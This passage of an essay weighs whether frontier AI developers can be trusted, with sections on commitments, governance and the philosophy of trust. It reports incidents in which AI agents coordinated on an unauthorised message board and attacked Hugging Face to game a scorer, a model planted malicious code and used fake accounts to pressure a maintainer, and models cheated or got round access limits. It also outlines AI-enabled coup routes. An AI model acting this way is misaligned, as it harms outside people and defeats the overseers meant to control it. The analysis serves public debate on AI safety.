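A dispute over a draft federal bill provides a good short summary of the case for and against Anthropic. In October, someone leaked the draft, which the company had shown to a few congressional offices. It would have overridden parts of state law and allowed the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement, arguing that the power to halt a model is large enough to need guarding against abuse. He also promised to revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the statement point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replying that some AI disasters cannot be undone, so the government should be able to block a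 model first and argue in court afterwards.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the company's answer missed the heart of the matter and published nine criticisms. Four were about speed:

- Anthropic had a team designing its own chips.
- It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- It was spending heavily on computing to accelerate AI research.
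- Claude was now leading 26 per cent of its AI development tasks.

Two were about loosened rules. One was the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the other was a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, which has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The last three were about Anthropic's dealings with Washington. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and had circulated the draft bill.

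Constantin reports that Amodei answered on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. They include the Pentagon dispute, the delay of Mythos and SB 53. The others are biological safeguards strict enough that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude, an essay of policy proposals, support for chip export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei also responded to Calvin's list. He called the four items about speed ordinary business that predated his September call for slower progress, defended the two looser rules as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the other three better.

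Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons, some not obvious to the public. The decisions vary a good deal as evidence of concern for safety. Biologists who pay for Claude resent its filters, so a purely commercial company would loosen them. But export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a company with no interest in safety might well favour them.

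The two lists are hard to weigh against each other because they cover different things. Nearly every item on Amodei's list is a case where Anthropic gave something up to make its own conduct or the law safer. Most of Calvin's items concern how fast and how freely the company moves, which also affects everyone else's pace. Calling the spending on chips and computing ordinary business does not answer the critics, who complain that ordinary business at the frontier is dangerous. Someone who thinks a year's delay for the whole field is worth more than any filter will find Calvin's first four items decisive, however long Amodei's list becomes.

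The criticism grew louder in November as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic AI risks, announced that it had signed a joint statement against the company's safety branding. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The next day Soares argued that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. He was not sure whether building it under those circumstances could be moral at all.

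On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

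The delay gained little time, but it still signaled that Anthropic was willing to hold back. Six weeks is a real sacrifice with a rival so close, and no accident forced Anthropic to make it. But if the most safety-minded developer can pause its largest project for six weeks and gain the world only a few days, no developer's restraint will gain much time unless the others join in.

### The rest of the industry

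Anthropic and OpenAI get most of the attention because they promised the most. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers used the White House's wording to break the commitments into 30 indicators. A company received one point for each indicator that its published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

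The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only that July. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta. Some of the 11 largely don't build models and had little to protect. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half.

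These figures measure what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or press reports, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies may even have good reason not to disclose their defences against theft. The method also explains how OpenAI could rank first at the end of the year in which its Superalignment team collapsed and its exit agreements became public. Neither event concerned a commitment to the White House, and companies do not usually publish documents about such events.

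Outside experts rate developers on more than their published promises. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai a D. Alibaba did slightly worse. In July 2025, no company had received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at or above human level. Companies founded on promises about safety, except xAI, therefore mostly do better than the others, but even the best of them is mediocre by the graders' standards. The Chinese companies' grades may be low partly because foreign graders see less of what those companies tell their own regulators.

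### Cheap promises and dear ones

No one can tell from the record how often a careful developer stays careful, because it covers only a handful of companies and they are not independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, the companies hire from each other, and all of them have faced the same influx of money since 2022.

Developers have, however, mostly accepted sacrifices with a foreseeable end, such as four months without general sales of Mythos, a few weeks without work on Astra, or six weeks without a training run. They have reversed, shrunk or never acted on the promises that called for sacrifices without limit: to pause for as long as safety required, to give a fifth of their computing power to a team with no product to sell, to cap investors' returns, and to stop competing when somebody else is winning. Hardin's example of the house sale fits this pattern.

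A good actor would have to keep a promise even when doing so cost it a lot of money, and circumstances have not yet forced that choice. No frontier developer has had strong evidence that its next model could cause a catastrophe while a rival was a few weeks behind and investors were waiting to be paid. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some reason to think it would hesitate in that situation, though its policy suggests it might then go ahead.

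## What good intentions do not supply: technical ability and authority

A developer with perfect motives that kept every promise could still cause a catastrophe because it didn't know how to prevent one. Even if it built the AI safely, it might have had no right to take the risk.

### The alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, which gives them little control over what it ends up pursuing. They can find the mistake and try again if the model is weak, but they may get only one attempt with a model that can outwit them.

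Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that countries couldn't do so by working together, even if they went slowly and a worldwide ban had stopped everyone else. A team of alchemists, they write, is no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist working alone. They conclude that at humanity's present level of knowledge, "it doesn't matter who's in charge".

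That conclusion combines the claim that the danger is very high with the claim that it hardly varies with the builder. Only the second undermines the case for a careful developer. If a careless developer would run a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careful one 50 per cent, the careful one is still well worth preferring. If the careful one would run 89 per cent, there is almost nothing to gain. With that one-point difference, a developer in the earlier break-even calculation with a 30 per cent chance of winning and no influence on its rivals would lower the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points, so even slight harm from haste would make its entry a mistake.

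A reader can therefore reject the certainty in the book's title and still accept the part of its argument that matters here. Mowshowitz does roughly this in his *Book Review*, amending the title to say that everyone *probably* dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions.

Alchemy is a good comparison in that diligence and honesty don't help much when nobody has a working theory. But alchemists never turned lead even partly into gold, whereas developers have made models that mostly do what people ask, and some models do this better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a method can work on every model too weak to defeat it and then fail on the first one strong enough. That is possible, but it is a claim about the limits of present methods, and the history of alchemy is not evidence for it.

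Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an institution could keep refusing to proceed, though they admit to knowing less about institutions than about machine intelligence. They suggest that people will tolerate about three delays before embarrassment pushes them to go ahead. The operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the disastrous attempt in 1986, and NASA had postponed the last flight of the space shuttle Challenger three times in quick succession. Two disasters are weak evidence for a specific number, but continued refusal would still be difficult, because somebody would have to turn down promising experiments for decades while capable colleagues offered cures for cancer.

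### What care should achieve, if Amodei is right

In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agrees that training a model is more like growing something than building it, but he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Pessimists argue that a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks they mistake this conceptual argument for proof, and he objects that it assumes an AI that relentlessly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find that models instead pick up a range of humanlike characters from the human writing they learn from, and that later training selects among them.

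Amodei does accept the milder worry that some models will behave in strange, persistent ways, a few of them destructive. In one of his examples, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find flaws in the tasks. Amodei can cite this as a case of careful people finding and fixing a fault, but Yudkowsky and Soares could cite it as evidence that the field lacks a working theory, since researchers who had one would have expected both the fault and the fix.

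If Amodei is right, misbehaviour should decline as developers work harder to prevent it, the most careful developers' models should behave noticeably better than others, and the improvement should carry over to unfamiliar situations and stronger models. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, each fix should mostly suppress the behaviour that people thought to test for, new kinds of misbehaviour should appear as models get stronger, and every developer should have similar trouble. Neither side expects today's models to kill everyone, so a year without a catastrophe is little evidence for either view.

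Amodei also named a target he thought feasible in 2026, which was to train Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic uses in training.

### What the models did in 2026

In July OpenAI was testing models with fewer safeguards than its products have. The tests used 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents (copies of a model working on their own) got stuck and found an unauthorised way to leave messages for other agents. Of the exercises the agents discussed, 93 per cent were among those 198.

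Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), summarised their findings under the same title. Over one week about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for such cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, but carried on. The investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people.

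OpenAI's conduct is more informative about ability. In late May, one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, but the agents soon had a new board. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

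Nobody at OpenAI wanted any of this. Better communication between two teams might have prevented the attack, which suggests an ordinary operational failure that a well-run company can fix. But OpenAI also discovered, only later, that an earlier training run had unintentionally rewarded attempts to probe systems outside the agents' tasks, and that these attempts had become more common during the run.

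The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. It had deliberately left internet access on while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

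Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. UK AISI reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may only have become better at recognising tests.

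Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour. Claude got round restrictions on data that required payment or special access, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies. These cases still matter because some may have come from the company's everyday use of Claude, where nobody had asked it to hack anything.

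METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. We would expect this if it mattered little who built the models. It is weak evidence, though, because a list of incidents doesn't show how often each company's models misbehave, and the companies that search hardest will have the most to report. Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, far from Amodei's target of "almost never", though the test had safeguards off and invited hacking. If the improvement in newer Claude models is real, it counts in his favour. None of these incidents tests what Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence, since none of the models was superintelligent.

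### Low risk, for now

Anthropic assesses these dangers in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the following day, points out that the company had raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its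 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops working as models improve, even if the developer remains just as careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned and a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it tried, and that safeguards fail half the time. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 per cent. If a later model is 80 per cent likely to be able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 4 per cent. To bring it back to 0.05 per cent, the developer would have to make misalignment and safeguard failure together eighty times less likely. This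 assumes the safeguards work as well against the later model, which is optimistic because a more capable model is probably better at evading them.

The argument may not hold for much longer. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

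Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is also getting harder to tell when the argument no longer holds. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so near the top that the tests can't measure further progress. The company's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

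A developer would then need good evidence that its model won't try to cause harm, or that someone would stop it if it tried. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that anyone can provide that evidence yet. Cotra's personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as still in its early stages. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has just learned to game them.

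This supports a more modest conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares's. Somebody may be able to build superintelligence safely with methods close to the present ones. But at the end of 2026 nobody, however honest, could know in advance that their attempt would be safe, and the definition of a good actor requires people to be *justified* in relying on that actor.

### Disclosure and correction

Developers can reply that finding, publishing and fixing faults is a sign of careful work. Amodei's essay lists monitoring and public disclosure as one of four main defences, because a company that reports a problem helps others look for the same one.

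Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of a developer acting with good intentions. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems three times during tests. While collecting material for METR in August, its staff found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that wanted to look good could have stopped after the first search. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened its controls.

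The same cases show the limits of this defence. The fourth incident dated from January, so Anthropic had missed it for about seven months. The August risk report also revealed an eleven-month gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse. OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning but excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry, though Greenblatt praised the access it gave as an excellent precedent. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

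Correction also depends on surviving the mistake. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied every crash, and no crash did enough damage to stop the industry from using what they found. AI developers can learn in the same way while their models are too weak to do irreparable damage. Disclosure makes this period extremely valuable and is a good reason to rely on a careful developer now. Once models can do such damage, it is a poor reason to rely on that developer unless the developer has learned enough to get the next model right the first time.

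### Who should set the pace

Even if a developer did learn enough, it would still have decided for everyone how much danger was acceptable along the way. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* who ought to make that decision. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. In his view, an industry should not shape its own regulation even when its leaders mean well.

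Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In an essay from early 2026, Amodei called legislation the only solution to the least responsible companies, and in September he wrote that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. But until legislators act, the companies decide. When Amodei delayed a training run by six weeks in November, nobody outside Anthropic could have extended the delay to twelve weeks or vetoed the run. People may think six weeks was about right and still object that they had no part in the decision.

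A successful developer's power would raise a separate problem. Yudkowsky's account of an adequate project assumed that the first working AGI would have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, criticises that plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if one group builds it safely while other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version eventually. But he denies that the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force. He suggests that it could instead show sceptical, influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they could help to bring in regulation.

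Critch also thinks merely intending to act for everyone does harm. A company with such a plan has to recruit people who can tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, and its staff will distrust outsiders and eventually each other. Rivals who hear about the plan will fear an attack and cut corners to finish first. He objects to AI companies preparing ways to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, though not to humanity developing them.

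One commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people contemplate acting alone because they don't expect governments to listen. Whether governments would listen is probably the real disagreement, and 2026 provides some evidence on each side. The summer's incidents, together with faster progress, persuaded many researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down, much as Critch hoped demonstrations would. But the resulting proposals in Congress had not become law by December.

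### Power in a few hands

Developers have acknowledged this danger themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what would happen if a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" controlled millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel laureate. He later includes AI companies in his ranking of those who might use AI to seize power, while admitting that this is awkward for the head of one to say. These companies own large data centres, train the models and know best how to use them.

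Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out how such a seizure might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone attempting a coup has always needed many other people, such as soldiers to take the buildings and officials to keep the state running, and those people could refuse. AI that can do their work removes the need to ask them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could give a small group control:

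- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person alone.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to build later ones, it can pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

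Politicians and generals could take some of these routes, but insiders at a frontier developer are unusually well placed to give a model secret loyalties or keep exclusive access to it, and they could do either before the model had any customers. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties.

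Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and present models would be too unreliable to help much with one. Agents told to seize a ministry might instead try to fool whatever system was grading them. But the same unreliability makes AI dangerous in other ways. Technical success makes the objection from authority more pressing, because as developers learn to make models do exactly what they are told, the risk of losing control falls but the risk of a takeover by whoever gives the orders rises.

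Benevolence doesn't remove the objection, for the same reason that it would be unwise to make even an admirable founder impossible to dismiss.

### The cost of not building

Amodei tells people who want developers to hold back that inaction also causes deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also repeats his warning that authoritarian states would build the technology instead.

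We can roughly estimate the strength of the medical argument against delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. A delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would, in expectation, save more of them than it lost. Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. Given Amodei's own account of how much an extra year or two would help, a delay of that length is probably justified.

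A developer with better risk estimates would still need the authority to act on them. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent. Doctors make an exception for people who are unconscious and will die without treatment, but the public can be asked and hasn't been. People would also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for a cure, while a healthy parent of small children might be appalled, and a single company's decision would bind them both.

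The argument about authoritarian states or careless rivals is harder to dismiss. If someone else is about to impose a greater risk, a careful developer may be reducing the danger that people face, and may not need their permission, just as a passenger can grab the wheel from a drunk driver without polling the other passengers. But this excuse applies only if the rival really is more dangerous and the developer's actions make people safer, which depends on the developer's own estimates of its rivals and itself. Even then, it permits the developer only to reduce the danger, not to speed up AI development or decide everyone's future.

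Requiring unanimous consent would stop anyone from building a road or testing a vaccine, since somebody would always refuse. Societies usually leave such decisions to a government that people can vote out. If Congress authorised a developer to take the risk, the developer would have much more legitimacy than it has now, although Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people who would bear that risk.

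## Whether some institution has to be trusted in any case

If Congress took the decision away from developers, people would have to rely on Congress. Defenders of careful developers can generalize this into a reply to their critics. Nobody can personally check everything that matters about a frontier model, so anyone who refuses to rely on developers has to rely on whoever stops, supervises or replaces them, such as a government, a treaty body, an auditor or the public at large. These also consist of people, whose motives, ability, freedom to stop and constancy are just as open to doubt. The objection that no developer can be trusted therefore applies to every arrangement and can't count against developers alone.

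The modest version of this reply is that critics must name the people they would rely on instead and judge them by the same standard. The ambitious version is that, since somebody has to be trusted, it is reasonable to trust a careful developer. The philosophers who have written about unavoidable trust give good support to the modest version but very little to the ambitious one.

### Why nobody can check everything

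Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by observing that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concludes that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, for instance that she has done the necessary research, and the layperson may be unable to follow the expert's own reasons. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment that no single university or national laboratory could have carried out. Many contributors to such papers don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

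Consulting a second expert doesn't end this dependence. A patient can ask other doctors which cardiologist is best, but Hardwig says that such a patient has "only extended and refined this reliance". A citizen who distrusts Anthropic's account of its models and turns to METR's is in the same position.

Hardwig's argument has limits, however. A chain of experts is sound only if somebody at the end of it has the evidence, and at the end of 2026 nobody has good evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. When the best experts disagree, he thinks a layperson should suspend belief if possible. He also lets laypeople refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions are a stronger objection from laypeople than from the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves. A developer with investors to satisfy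 clearly has an interest in the outcome. Hardwig's argument is also only about belief. A patient who accepts the cardiologist's diagnosis can still refuse the operation, but the public can't refuse a model.

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts that people depend on experts but argues that laypeople still have evidence. If Almassi is right, a developer's record of kept and broken promises is evidence even for an outsider who could never read its code.

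In *Trust and Power*, the sociologist Luhmann argues that the need for trust is more basic than reliance on experts. Without any trust, he writes, a person could not even get up in the morning. Such a person couldn't distrust anything in particular either, because taking precautions against one danger means relying on other things, as somebody who locks the door against burglars relies on the lock.

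Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) distinguishes trust from confidence. People are confident that cars won't suddenly leave the road and hit them, and they don't consider alternatives. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, such as buying a used car, and they may regret the choice. By this definition most people don't trust AI developers, because they had no choice about the risk. Luhmann adds that elections can to some extent turn confidence into trust. That is a reason to prefer an elected government's decision to a company's, even if the government is no more competent, since voters who regret their choice can make a different one.

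O'Neill comes closest to the conclusion that defenders of developers need. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) says there is no complete answer to who will guard the guardians, and that even elaborate measures to keep people honest ultimately rest on trust. The full text of the lecture, the BBC's *Spreading Suspicion* (2002), adds that a longer series of guarantees is no better than a short one unless it ends in a trusted source, and that it isn't rational to withhold trust just because a guarantee is missing. This is a fair objection to critics who demand proof that a developer will behave, but it doesn't apply to those who point to a conflict of interest or a broken promise.

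### Who watches the watchers

The question of who will guard the guardians comes from the Roman poet Juvenal. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, explains that Juvenal was writing about wives. He thought a husband who distrusted his wife would gain nothing by having her guarded, because he couldn't trust the guards either. Plato was more hopeful, and thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need supervision. *Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) gives modern examples of untrustworthy guardians, such as a monitor who takes bribes to ignore overfishing and an official who diverts taxes into his own account.

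For frontier AI, the series of watchers might run from a company's safety team to an outside evaluator, a regulator, a legislature and finally the voters, who learn much of what they know about AI from the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous fault and that each watcher misses such a fault one time in five. The chance of an undetected fault is then 2 per cent with one watcher and 0.4 per cent with two, provided the watchers fail independently. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that they all share a blind spot, perhaps because they all study transcripts that the company selected, the chance of an undetected fault stays at 1 per cent or higher however many watchers there are. Adding a second watcher who would fail for different reasons therefore reduces the risk more than adding a dozen similar ones.

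Watchers also create problems. Shapiro (2016), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, argues that the rules, entry requirements and policing that societies use to keep agents faithful give people new opportunities for abuse. When these arrangements fail, the public often responds by giving even more trust. O'Neill describes a milder problem, which is that schools judged by officials on exam results have a reason to choose the easier exam, even if it is educationally worse.

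The criminologist Braithwaite would build distrust deeply into institutions so that people could trust each other in daily life. Madison's plan for the branches of government was similar. It avoids an endless chain of watchers by having institutions check each other. An opposition party gains by exposing the government, a newspaper gains by exposing either, and a court can overrule all of them, so the system doesn't need a final watcher who is perfectly trustworthy. But these checks work slowly. They have brought down many corrupt ministers after the event, but acting afterward is little help if the first serious failure can't be undone.

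### From "unavoidable" to "acceptable"

The ambitious version of the argument fails because trusting a particular institution can be unacceptable even if some trust is unavoidable. O'Neill says she might trust her bank with her current account but not with her life savings. Almost everyone needs a bank, but that isn't enough to determine which bank to use or how much to leave in it.

Luhmann himself considers deriving rules of conduct from the fact that people can't live without trust, but calls the resulting principles "inherently reversible and of questionable value". This one is easy to reverse, because if the need to trust somebody justifies trusting Anthropic, it also justifies trusting OpenAI, the American president or the Chinese Communist Party.

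The argument also treats trust as a fixed quantity that people can move but not reduce. A developer asked to judge whether a new kind of mind is safe would need a science that nobody has. An official can confirm that the chips in a certain building are switched off without any such science. The official could be lazy or corrupt, but a different official can repeat the check the next morning. Whether moving trust to another party is an improvement depends on how hard the new task is, how bad the worst failure would be, and whether anybody else could notice and correct it.

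Critics of developers sometimes make a similar mistake. They list a company's failings and conclude in favor of a government takeover, without asking whether the government would have the same failings.

### Five arrangements

The best-known case for a national project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects the American government to take charge of building superintelligence, much as it took charge of the atomic bomb, and he thinks it should. In his view, a start-up can't keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and a technology that could overthrow governments belongs under a public chain of command rather than a chief executive. This is a serious answer to the objection from authority, at least for Americans. But the leaders of a project meant to beat China would find it very hard to stop if that let China catch up. It would also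 be hard to keep the project's commitments constant, since the person in command can change every four years.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on development by everyone else. The proposal leaves aside whether this is politically feasible.

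In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an international project can't replace a ban, because without a ban everywhere else the project wouldn't have the time it needs. Anyone who favours such a project therefore has to trust both the people enforcing the ban and the people building the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want only the ban, because they doubt that any institution could keep refusing to proceed. They hope that people will eventually build smarter-than-human AI after finding ways to raise the intelligence of human adults.

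In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) wants to close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing powerful AI tools that lack the full combination. Governments would require developers to account for their computing power, and would set hard limits on how much anyone may use to train or run a model. Developers of systems with the full combination would be strictly liable for any harm, and the riskiest systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which could have security measures built in. But whoever controlled those measures would have a good deal of power over everyone who uses the chips. Aguirre also wants "humanity as a whole" to make any decision to go further, but humanity can decide only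 through governments and their representatives.

Supporters of openly released models also start from distrust. In September, the technology investor Gavin Baker responded to Amodei's call for slower progress with a post saying, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, but observed that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a few people in control of superintelligence either. They conclude that nobody should build it, whereas Baker's objection points towards spreading the technology among many people. They disagree because Baker's objection is about who will control the AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will control it.

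Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, makes the fullest case for the wide release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that concentrating advanced AI behind a few of them creates "single points of failure". It also argues that outsiders can study open models, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories by 2 August. Many of them stand to gain. Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune* that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia.

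Anthropic refused to sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but rejected the claim that openness necessarily makes AI safer or favours defenders. He wanted compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admitted that a ban on open models would protect companies like his from competition.

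The letter concedes that once developers release weights they can no longer control them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Wide release therefore also requires trusting everyone who can run the model. If a million people can run a model that makes mass murder feasible, and one in a million would use it that way, the expected number of attackers is one. Open release offers real protection against a small group seizing power through exclusive access, but it protects least against a lone attacker, especially in biology, where nobody can distribute a vaccine as fast as a software patch.

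| Arrangement | Whom people rely on | To do what | If they fail or betray that trust | Whether others can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
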